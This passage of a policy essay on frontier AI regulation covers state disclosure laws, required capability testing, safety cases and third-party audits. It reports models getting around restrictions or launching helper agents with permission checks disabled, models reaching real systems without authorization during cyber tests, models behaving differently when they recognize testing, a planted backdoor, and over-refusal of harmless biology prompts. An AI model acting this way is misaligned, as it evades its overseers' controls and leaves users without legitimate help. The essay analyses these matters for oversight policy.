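A developer that expects scrutiny may also behave better before anyone reads its disclosures. Charnock and colleagues cited a finding that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. But this effect would probably fade if companies learned that nobody was reading their disclosures.

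Evidence on whether companies disclose relevant facts is mixed. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by academics, scores developers out of 100 on what they reveal about their data, computing, models and users. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, when IBM got 95 and xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. The questions changed between editions, which may explain part of the fall. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, gave no company more than a C+ in the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index. Both sets of scores predate SB 53's entry into force, so they mainly show what companies disclosed voluntarily.

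Companies also didn't reliably keep their voluntary promises. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had done what they promised in 2023 and 2024. The average score was a little over 50% overall and 17% for protecting model weights. A low score may mean that a company kept its promise without publicizing it, which is quite likely for security. Chinese companies have made similar promises. Zhang and colleagues noted that DeepSeek had reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive cyber capabilities without publishing the evaluations.

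SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. The exception is fair to honest companies, but they can still be wrong. Bengio and colleagues reported that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. A developer could therefore test a model and sincerely report that it lacks a dangerous capability it has.

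It is also doubtful that enough qualified people will read the disclosures. In late September, about three months before the law was due to take effect, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* reported the New York office's first full-time hire (Spangler, 2026). In November the state's Attorney General announced a separate unit to enforce the law (*New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, EconoTimes, 2026). For now, the office's very small staff is preparing to receive reports from some of the world's most technically sophisticated companies, though it can probably grow because developers have to pay the office's costs.

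Few other people will see the confidential material. California and New York exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from their public-records laws. The public will get annual reports with anonymized, aggregated information, beginning in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. There are so few frontier developers that officials may have to leave out a great deal to keep them anonymous. States can share reports with one another, and *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests doing this through a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

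There is little evidence yet about whether officials will act, since two of the three state laws aren't in force. An early dispute in California suggests what they will have to decide. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI said it had complied with the law because it read the framework as requiring those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods, though it conceded that the wording was ambiguous. The watchdog could make its accusation only because OpenAI had published both its framework and its assessment of the model. But OpenAI had also written the rule, and the ambiguous wording gave it a defense.

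The best examples of developers changing their practices come from giving outsiders more access than a written report provides. Charnock and colleagues described how Anthropic and OpenAI let British and American government testers try non-public versions of their safeguards. The testers found ways around the safeguards, and the companies used the results to strengthen them. A staff member of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. A quarterly summary sent to an official is unlikely to achieve as much, because in these cases the companies cooperated willingly and the testers could work on the systems themselves.

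### Anthropic's promise to pause

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* observed that much of SB 53 requires what major companies already claimed to do. The law's main value may therefore be to stop them from backsliding. Since 2023, Anthropic had promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up with their capabilities. An early test of the law came in February 2026, when the company removed its commitment to pause unilaterally.

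Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The company also cited slow progress in government and the difficulty of telling when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. It promised to publish a safety roadmap and regular risk reports instead.

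So publishing the promise did not bind Anthropic to keep it. SB 53, which was already in force, doesn't prevent this kind of change either. A large developer has to follow its framework, but it can rewrite the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so a company that expected to break a commitment could amend it first.

Anthropic's reasoning is defensible, and it fits the economic argument that one careful company can't end a race. But a promise to pause matters most when pausing is expensive, so a promise that the company will drop under competitive pressure commits it to little. Because the policy was public, outsiders could see the change and critics could dispute the reasons given for it. If the policy had been an internal memo, Anthropic could have dropped it without anyone outside noticing.

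If the state fines companies for breaking their own frameworks, they have an incentive to promise less and in vaguer terms. New York's requirement of detail may help somewhat. A legislature could go further and set minimum commitments, but it would then be writing safety standards, which supporters of disclosure usually hope to avoid for now.

### Internal models

Release reports come too late for anything that a model does inside the company beforehand. The RAISE Act copies SB 53's quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule itself, while in New York the office has to agree to it. The EU code requires a description of how the company has used a model, including in developing other models. None of these rules spells out which facts about internal use a developer should report, so Charnock and colleagues proposed a list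 under four headings:

- **Capabilities:** how internal models score on tests of AI research, and what share of the computing spent on running models goes to them.
- **Usage:** whether the models work for seconds or for days without a person steering them, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
- **Safety mitigations:** which safeguards the company uses, and whether it has tried to make its models fool them.
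- **Governance:** which uses the company forbids, and who has access.

The proportion of changes that an expert reviews seems especially useful because it would be a single measure of how much people still check the work that goes into the next model. A company could inflate this proportion by having staff approve changes after a quick glance, which is presumably why Charnock and colleagues also wanted to know how the reviewers work.

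Some of this information could reveal a new training run to competitors well before release, and details of the safeguards could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, evade them. Charnock and colleagues proposed publishing only general summaries and giving the rest to regulators or to outsiders bound by confidentiality agreements. They admitted that this would not fully protect a company's reputation if its practices were alarming, but from the public's point of view that is a reason for disclosure.

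### Small models for outside study

Another proposal would have developers disclose a working model. In *Position*, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Martian proposed that any company releasing a frontier model should also release a small "analog" of it within one to three months. The analog would have between 0.5% and 5% as many parameters, train on the same data and then learn from the large model's outputs. Anyone could download and study it.

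This helps only if discoveries about the small model carry over to the large one. In one experiment that Upadhyay and colleagues cited, researchers planted a backdoor that made a particular trigger set off harmful behavior. In a model with half a billion parameters, they found a "steering vector", an adjustment to the model's internal activity that suppresses the behavior. They then translated the vector for models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, where it cut the trigger's success rate from about 100% to under 5%.

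That is encouraging, but the larger models were only three to six times the size of the small one. Under the proposal they would be 20 to 200 times the size. A second cited study found similar representations of words in models from 1 to 70 billion parameters. That range is much wider, but the study didn't show that dangerous behavior transfers across it. Some dangers may not exist in the small model. If it can't plan an escape from a test, studying it won't reveal whether the large model would try.

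Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an 8-billion-parameter analog would cost $92,759, most of it for 5,700 hours of training on a graphics chip at about $12.29 an hour. This is too low if the analog has to train on the same data as the full model. With 20 trillion tokens, training takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^13), or about 10^24 operations. A chip that performed 10^15 operations a second, roughly the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 at ordinary training precision, would need about 270,000 hours, which would cost more than $3 million at the same hourly rate. A frontier developer could easily afford that too. It is less certain that findings from the analog would apply to the full model, but a voluntary trial with a few companies could test this cheaply.

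### Secrets, costs and free speech

Companies worry that disclosure will expose trade secrets or help attackers. SB 53 and the RAISE Act let a developer redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. Redaction deals with most of the problem in public documents, though a company could redact too much and expect nobody to challenge it. Confidential reports create a different risk, because a state office holding accounts of every leading developer's internal weaknesses would be an attractive target for spies. Sharing the reports between states would create more such targets.

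The cost to small firms seems a weak objection to these laws. The main duties apply only to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, which alone costs many millions of dollars. Stating the model's release date and languages adds almost nothing to that cost. But Brookings pointed out that investors and customers may come to expect such reports from startups too, so some of the cost could spread to firms that the law exempts. To limit duplication, all three states allow companies to satisfy certain state duties by complying with an equivalent federal standard, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). Congress has not yet enacted a comprehensive framework for the states to defer to, though.

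A more serious legal objection comes from the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which limits the government's power to compel speech. Since 1985 the Supreme Court has been fairly lenient when a state requires a business to include plain, uncontroversial facts in its advertising. Courts have been stricter about opinions. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with the social media company X against a California law that would have made platforms report how they define and moderate content such as hate speech. The court thought this probably compelled companies to take positions on contested questions. In another case that year, it objected to requiring reports on how online services might harm children, even though the reports would have gone to the state, not the public.

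A developer could argue that its model's potential to cause a catastrophe is just as contested. The state could reply that it is asking what tests the company ran on its own product and what they showed, and that the company chooses its own thresholds. This reply is convincing for test results and release dates, but less so for a developer's overall judgment of catastrophic risk. A court could strike down a requirement to disclose that judgment and leave the rest of the law in place.

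### Whether disclosure should come first

Several authors see disclosure as the first stage of a longer strategy. Winter and Bullock, who call theirs "radical optionality", assume that AI as consequential as the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do, that governments will have to oversee it somehow, and that building the capacity to do so takes years. They therefore want governments to collect information and hire experts now, and put off detailed restrictions until they know more. They would spend almost without limit on this, since they think even a 5% chance of improving the outcome would justify the money. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors free markets, similarly called mandated transparency "the right starting point", since advances in AI would soon make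 detailed rules obsolete.

Early rules sometimes go wrong. Winter and Bullock give the example of the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American law on home taping that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. But a bad disclosure rule does less damage than a bad prohibition, and officials can learn from the disclosures. Singer and colleagues similarly defended SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy.

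People who want stricter rules can object that the strategy works only if governments notice the danger in time and then act quickly. If AI progress accelerates sharply, companies may make the important decisions while a government spends two years reading reports. Legislators may also treat a transparency law as proof that they have dealt with the problem. Winter and Bullock replied that these critics should support the strategy anyway, because a treaty against frontier development or a moratorium on data centers had no realistic chance of becoming law soon. That is a good reason to accept disclosure as a minimum, but it doesn't show that disclosure is enough.

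Opponents of regulation have the opposite worry, that an office created to read reports will start issuing orders. They have some grounds for this in New York. Spangler reported that when Governor Hochul announced the oversight office's first full-time employee, she also said the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". Winter and Bullock would probably not object if the office had by then learned enough to judge whether a kill switch would work. The office could not learn this from disclosures alone if developers had never tried to find out whether one would work.

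## What required tests can show

What officials learn from required tests depends on what the testers measured and how hard they tried. Even a careful test is much better at proving that a model is dangerous than that it is safe.

### Kinds of evaluation

A test of dangerous ability measures whether a model can do something harmful if it tries, such as planning how to obtain a pathogen. Testers usually turn off the model's safeguards first, because a refusal would hide what it can do. A test of tendency measures how the model behaves when it has a choice, for example whether it lies under pressure. A test of safeguards measures how difficult it is to get harmful help from the finished product, with its refusals and filters working. An uplift trial measures how much the model affects people's success by comparing those who have it with those who don't.

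A model can do well on one kind of test and badly on another. In September 2026 Anthropic released a single model in two versions, Claude Fable 5.1 for the public and Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for approved users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the company's tests of the model, reports that the model beat the average expert on a set of virology questions, a worrying result about ability. In tests of tendency, the model was somewhat more likely than an earlier one, Claude Opus 5, to believe users who claimed an authorization it could not check. In tests of safeguards, the company found no evidence of a critical "jailbreak" (a technique that defeats the safeguards) for the public version.

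A law that requires "testing" without specifying the kind lets the developer decide whether to test a model's abilities, its tendencies or the strength of its safeguards. For a model that the public can reach only through the company's servers, the safeguards may matter most. But thieves who copied the weights could run the model without the company's filters, and then only its abilities and tendencies would matter.

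### From a threat to a verdict

Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1 for chemical and biological weapons shows how a developer gets from identifying a threat to making a decision. The company defines two levels of danger. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known weapons with catastrophic potential and use them. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon of this kind.

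Nobody can test either ability directly without helping to make a weapon, so the company uses substitute tasks. For CB-1 it ran three kinds of automated test and decided in advance which scores would be notable:

| Test | Notable result | Mythos 5.1's result |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology planning tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
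| Designing DNA that evades suppliers' safety screening | Meeting every criterion for all 10 pathogens | Met every criterion for 1 of 10 |

The testers also had to draw out the model's full ability, which researchers call elicitation. For these tests and the exercises with human experts, Anthropic used an earlier "helpful-only" version of the model, without the usual training against harmful requests. The human testers generally gave it web search, research tools and extra time to reason. Even so, this version occasionally refused or underperformed on a small share of the hazardous tasks. Anthropic concluded that the model might have crossed the CB-1 line, and the company applied the matching protections, as it had for earlier models.

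The CB-2 decision depended much more on human judgment. Experts developed attack scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2, which meant the model would save an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third rated it 0.

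In a separate exercise, five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defense against an imaginary crop disease. Two teams had a specialist in plant disease and three had a general microbiologist. Graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought they could not have completed the task without the model.

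Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 did not reach CB-2 because the model rarely produced original ideas, showed poor strategic judgment, and made mistakes that only someone with considerable expertise would catch. The company still kept expanded biological safeguards on the public version.

The crop exercise seems to conflict with this verdict, because CB-2 is about replacing specialists and Anthropic accepted that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. But the exercise involved only five teams and ended with a plan, while CB-2 covers everything up to the use of a weapon. Anthropic also noted that some of the weaknesses that kept the model below the threshold may have been more pronounced in the helpful-only version its experts used. If so, it cleared the model partly because of a defect in the version it tested, although it saw some of the same problems in the final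 model.

The verdict still seems reasonable, but it is a judgment about mixed evidence. Anthropic had already called the same decision about the earlier Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. Later in September, the company also kept Claude Opus 5.5 below CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 explains that the model had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had counted against Mythos 5.1.

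### Why a clean result proves little

A test of a model's abilities shows the minimum it can do. If testers get the model to do something dangerous even once, it has that ability. Failure may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers used the wrong prompts, allowed too little time or chose the wrong task. Someone more skilled or more patient may later get the same model to do more.

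When testers measure how often a model misbehaves or its safeguards fail, statistics can set a maximum, but it is often surprisingly high. Suppose that the true failure rate is *p* and that a tester runs *n* independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At the usual 95% confidence level, the tester can rule out only those rates that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. The highest rate left standing satisfies:

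(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 / 3,000, or 0.1%. If people use the model 10 million times a day, that rate would mean 10,000 failures a day. To lower this upper limit to one failure a day, the tester would need about 30 million trials without a failure.

The true rate may be far below this maximum, and most failures will do no serious damage. But the calculation also assumes that the trials are representative of real use, which isn't true of an attacker who spends a week looking for the one prompt that works. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model getting around restrictions, or starting helper agents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. The company described these cases as attempts to finish the user's task rather than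 to pursue a goal of the model's own. At 10 million responses a day, a rate just under 0.01% would still mean almost 1,000 such cases daily.

A positive result also needs careful interpretation. It proves that the model can do the task in the test, but the model may still not be able to help a real person do harm. By the time of the trial described next, the best models were already outperforming experts on written questions about laboratory work, but it was much less clear whether that ability would help a beginner working in a laboratory.

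### A trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported the largest public experiment on this question. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block hazardous biology questions.

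The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks together modeled building a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

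The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce this difference. On growing cells alone, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, which narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also got further on average, with a higher proportion completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

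The trial was too small to show that AI does not help novices. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. When the researchers combined the results of all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect, but it is consistent with either a modest benefit or none.

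The participants' experience helps explain the result. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often supplied wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample sterile. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells.

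Better models could remove several of these obstacles, and the trial cannot show whether they already have. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their estimate as a worst case, since specialized biology models had already reduced some of the errors and users were likely to become more skilled. But the trial left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, steps that would make a real attempt harder. The results appeared about six months after the last session. By September, Anthropic was treating its models as able to help people with basic scientific training, and a trial of models from 2025 cannot show whether that is correct.

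### Safety cases

A single test that finds no danger does not show that a system is safe enough. A safety case is meant to show that. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a standard definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The method began formally in the British nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers are supposed to start the document when they start designing a system and keep it current until they retire the system.

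*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. The simplest argument is that the model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Once that stops being true, the developer has to argue instead that its safeguards work, or that the model would not use its dangerous abilities.

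Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) worked out the simplest argument for the case of cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. The developer lists the ways a model could contribute to serious harm, derives test tasks from each, specifies the test conditions, and connects the results to the overall claim. The developer has to justify each step separately. For example, failing a test that is easier than the real attack is good evidence that a model could not carry out the attack, but only if the testers gave it the tools an attacker would have.

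If a developer explains why it thinks its test scores show that a system is safe, critics can find the weak step in the argument. With only a list of scores, they have to guess the developer's reasoning. A regulator could also accept different arguments for different systems instead of writing one test into law for all of them.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains a long argument of this kind about whether the company's models might cause a catastrophe through bad goals of their own. One of the eight main claims it rests on is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severely wrong goals across most situations without the company knowing. Four arguments support this claim, and each is weaker on its own. For example, experience with earlier models makes such hidden goals "unlikely", and the particular training methods make them "somewhat unlikely".

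Several weak arguments can legitimately support a strong conclusion if they are independent. Suppose each of the four arguments cuts the odds of hidden bad goals by an invented factor of five. Together they would cut the odds by a factor of 625. But if all four assume that the company would have noticed bad goals in the past, and this assumption is wrong, together they may be little stronger than one argument. A regulator reading a safety case would need to spend much of its time checking whether the arguments are independent.

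Another of Anthropic's eight claims is that it has thought of enough ways for things to go wrong. This is probably the hardest of the eight to support with evidence, because people can't design a test for a danger they haven't thought of.

Safety cases can also make an organization complacent. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) compares AI companies with NASA before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers had recorded damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters on earlier flights, but each safe return made the next launch easier to approve. Managers eventually expected the engineers to prove that a launch was unsafe. Barkett and colleagues see the same pattern when a company treats a passed test and an uneventful release as proof that the model and the test were sound. They recommend that developers treat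 past releases as "precedent rather than proof" and gather fresh evidence for each more capable generation.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to a company that revises its argument when the evidence changes. Anthropic, for example, raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in 2026, after a series of security incidents. But *Challenger* is a good reason for a law to require companies to update their safety cases, since a safety case that is never updated would encourage the habit that Barkett and colleagues describe.

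### Whether tests would catch a sudden jump

Anthropic released the next version of its model on November 9, again with stricter safeguards on Fable than on Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). It judged that Mythos 5.2 was still below CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that decision but not with how the company reached it.

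The figures Mowshowitz quoted from the new system card rose again. In the latest team exercises, most participants thought that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5 less than two months earlier. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how original its ideas were.

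Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic had not made clear what higher number would have changed its mind. Each model is a little better than the last, and each time the company decides that the improvement is not enough. He expected a step change with some model, when somebody works out how to overcome the remaining weaknesses, and was "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance."

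Two events could count as a step change. First, a new model might have much better judgment than its predecessor. Anthropic tests several versions during training as well as the final one, so its experts would have a fair chance of noticing this if they got the model to show what it could do. Second, users might find a technique that makes up for the poor judgment of a model already on sale, perhaps by having another model check its work. Tests before release could not detect this second change because the technique would not have been invented yet.

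Anthropic has a partial answer to both, because it already applies extra biological safeguards to public models it places below CB-2. If it misses a jump in capability, ordinary users will still face those safeguards. The safeguards would do less to stop a dishonest approved user of Mythos, and the company's filters would not stop someone who had stolen the weights.

Mowshowitz's complaint about numbers is easier to act on. A law could require developers to state before testing which results would change their decision. Anthropic did this for its automated CB-1 tests. Doing the same for expert judgments would be harder, and a bad number chosen early could be worse than none. But even a rough commitment, such as a feasibility score that would trigger an outside review, would make it harder for developers to change the threshold after seeing the results.

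### Results that expire and tasks that are too easy to measure

Opponents of required testing can point out that results go out of date. Newer models made the novice trial outdated within months, and safeguards can change even when the model doesn't. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes how SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, now regularly gives a range of models the same 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless. The same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. Most models were stable between early October and early November, but one of Anthropic's went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to about 57%.

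That change was probably an improvement, since refusing harmless questions makes a model less useful for medicine. But a company could just as easily weaken a safeguard by accident after publishing a good result. The obvious remedy is to repeat the tests. This is cheap for a set of prompts that a computer can grade but expensive for an eight-week laboratory trial, so the tests that are easiest to keep current tend to be the ones that measure real harm least directly.

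A related complaint is that developers measure what is easy to measure. Anthropic plans to drop its DNA-screening test partly because it has become increasingly concerned that a good score does not show whether the designs would work biologically. The automatic grader could pass a useless design and fail a sound one. Outside testers face similar limits. METR (2026) had 10 business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 before its release and used five tasks, mainly to find out whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. It stated that the work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in the company's policies. An official who knew only that outsiders had tested the model might easily assume that the tests were meant to verify compliance.

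Defenders of testing can reply that a poor measure is better than none if everybody knows its limits. A law could require developers to report what each test leaves out and to combine cheap automated tests with occasional trials on people. That would help, but somebody in government would have to understand the tests well enough to notice when a developer had avoided the difficult ones.

Models may also behave differently when they recognize they are being tested, which Bengio and colleagues gave as one reason reliable testing before release has become harder.

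### Danger before the release test

Tests just before release, like release reports, come too late to prevent harm that a model does inside the company beforehand, and the testing itself can be dangerous. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) reported that the company's models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations during security tests. Anthropic had begun looking only after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, from January, that the first search had missed. In all four, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The models were running without the safeguards Anthropic adds to released products, as is normal in such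 tests.

These cases are a reason to test earlier and in better isolation, not to test less. Without the exercises, Anthropic would know less about what its models can do, and somebody else might have found out first. Its Risk Report describes a review before internal deployment, and a law could require such a review. Training has no equally natural checkpoint, because a model's abilities can grow between tests. More frequent tests would shorten the gaps but cost more, and each would carry some risk if the isolation failed.

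### Results that outsiders cannot reproduce

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argued in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that the most important claims in AI safety are often the hardest to check, which they call an "evidential inversion". Researchers routinely share the code and data behind a minor result in image recognition. But when a company announces that outside experts found that its model gives no dangerous help with weapons, it almost never publishes the procedure or the reasons for its threshold.

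Vishwarupe and colleagues use the example of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026. They chose it because the company had been unusually open. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and the British government's AI Security Institute tested the model independently. But Anthropic had redacted key sections of the assessment, and outsiders could not rerun the work behind its main safety claims.

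Companies have good reasons for some of this secrecy. An attacker could learn from a detailed test for biological weapons, and a developer could train its next model on published questions and get a meaninglessly high score. The proposal therefore sets three levels of disclosure. Authors would publish everything needed to repeat a test when that is safe. When it isn't, they would show the material to a confidential panel or approved auditors and publish a summary. If they could not share it even in confidence, they could still mention the result but could not use it to claim that a model is below a threshold or fit for release.

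The third rule is the most demanding, and it seems right. A company may have excellent reasons for keeping its evidence secret, but they don't give anyone else a reason to believe its conclusion. The proposal's main weakness is that it covers papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but not system cards, which developers publish themselves. A legislature could apply the same rule to the safety claims developers make to regulators. Anthropic's CB-2 decisions would then need a confidential review of the experts' scenarios and ratings, and the value of that review would depend on the reviewers' independence.

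## Who carries out tests and audits

Developers still do most of the safety testing on their own models. They understand the systems best and have full access to them, but a bad result may prevent them from releasing a model. A legislature that wants someone else to test the models can require developers to pay an outside auditor, let licensed private bodies compete to verify compliance, or send government staff to run tests inside the company.

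| Who tests | Access | Independence | Skill | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Complete | None | Highest, because its staff built the system | Lowest |
| An auditor the developer pays | Whatever the contract allows | Weak if the developer also chooses the auditor | High, but at few organizations | Hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars, paid by the developer |
| Competing licensed bodies | Whatever the license requires | Depends on how well the government supervises them | Potentially high, since they can pay market salaries | Fees for developers, plus public money for supervision |
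| Government staff inside the company | Potentially complete | No need to please a client, but open to political pressure | Limited by public salaries | Falls mostly on taxpayers |

An outside "audit" can mean two weeks of access to a finished model or several years of access to a company's internal records.

### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" to indicate how far people can rely on an audit. They stressed that their cost estimates were very uncertain.

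| Level | Typical length | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited (AAL-1) | Weeks to a few months | One system, with its safeguards on or off, and some internal documents | Undisclosed systems, and staff who don't do what the documents describe | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| Moderate (AAL-2) | Months | Several systems in more depth, samples of training logs, full safety cases, staff in several departments | Deliberate concealment, and problems outside the samples | $1 million or more |
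| High (AAL-3) | Years | Every model from the inside, and any process or decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| Very high (AAL-4) | Continuous | All of this plus the computing hardware, with unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that no expert has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

For limited assurance, auditors largely rely on what the company tells them about anything they can't see. They might conclude that they found no evidence in three weeks of testing that the model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. For moderate assurance, they repeat some of the company's own tests, confirm that the model they examined is the one customers get, and ask staff how the company actually decided to release it. These checks could reveal that a company had reported only its favorable results.

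At the high assurance level, auditors have the right to investigate anything that worries them, and Brundage and colleagues think someone other than the company should pay for the audit. At the very high level, auditors assume that the company is trying to cheat. This level would suit an agreement between the United States and China, because neither side would trust the other's developers.

Brundage and colleagues recommended limited assurance for frontier AI in general and, in the near term, moderate assurance for the leading companies. They thought high assurance might become feasible in early 2027 at the earliest. METR's review of Claude Opus 5.5 was short even for a limited-assurance review.

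An audit can be right about a product and still mislead people about the company. The public chatbot may be well controlled while an internal research model has much broader permissions. Staff may switch on a new tool the week after the auditors leave. Or the company may protect its public service but leave the servers that store its model weights exposed. These are good reasons to audit the whole company, which requires at least moderate assurance.

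Cost is a weak reason to exempt large developers from audits. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the level at which California's heavier duties begin, a $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of revenue. The same audit could ruin a startup, so it would be sensible to require less of small developers unless their models were unusually dangerous.

### When the company chooses and pays

An auditor who gives a client bad news may lose that client, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient even if nobody asks them to be. Some of the best evidence on how much this incentive matters comes from Indian factories.

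*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the state of Gujarat. The state already required such plants to have private auditors measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers randomly picked 233 plants for a new system and left the rest under the old one. They assigned auditors to the 233 plants at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, they also tied the auditors' pay to accuracy.

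Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly when the plant wasn't paying them. Plants under the new system reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants.

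So the conflict of interest is real, and changing the auditors' incentives can greatly reduce it. The experiment doesn't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced several together. The repeat measurements may have been essential, and they would be harder to copy for AI. An engineer can measure a smokestack's emissions and compare the reading with a legal limit, but two honest teams could disagree about whether a model would help someone make a weapon. A second evaluation would therefore be a much weaker check on the first.

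Random assignment would also help less among the five to ten frontier companies in the United States. With so few companies and auditors, an auditor could expect to audit the same company again soon, or might hope to work there. Brundage and colleagues therefore want waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. In Gujarat, the plants probably responded because the reports went to a regulator that could close a plant. An honest report that only the company's directors read might change much less.

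Central payment seems the easiest part to adopt. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a proposal for pooled industry funding, under a rule that "auditees can pay but not select". If ten developers each paid $1 million into a fund, a public body could choose the auditors and buy each developer an audit at roughly the moderate level.

### Making private regulators compete

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a more ambitious system in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argued that governments know too little about AI to write good detailed rules, and that an industry regulating itself does not answer to voters. Their system would work like this:

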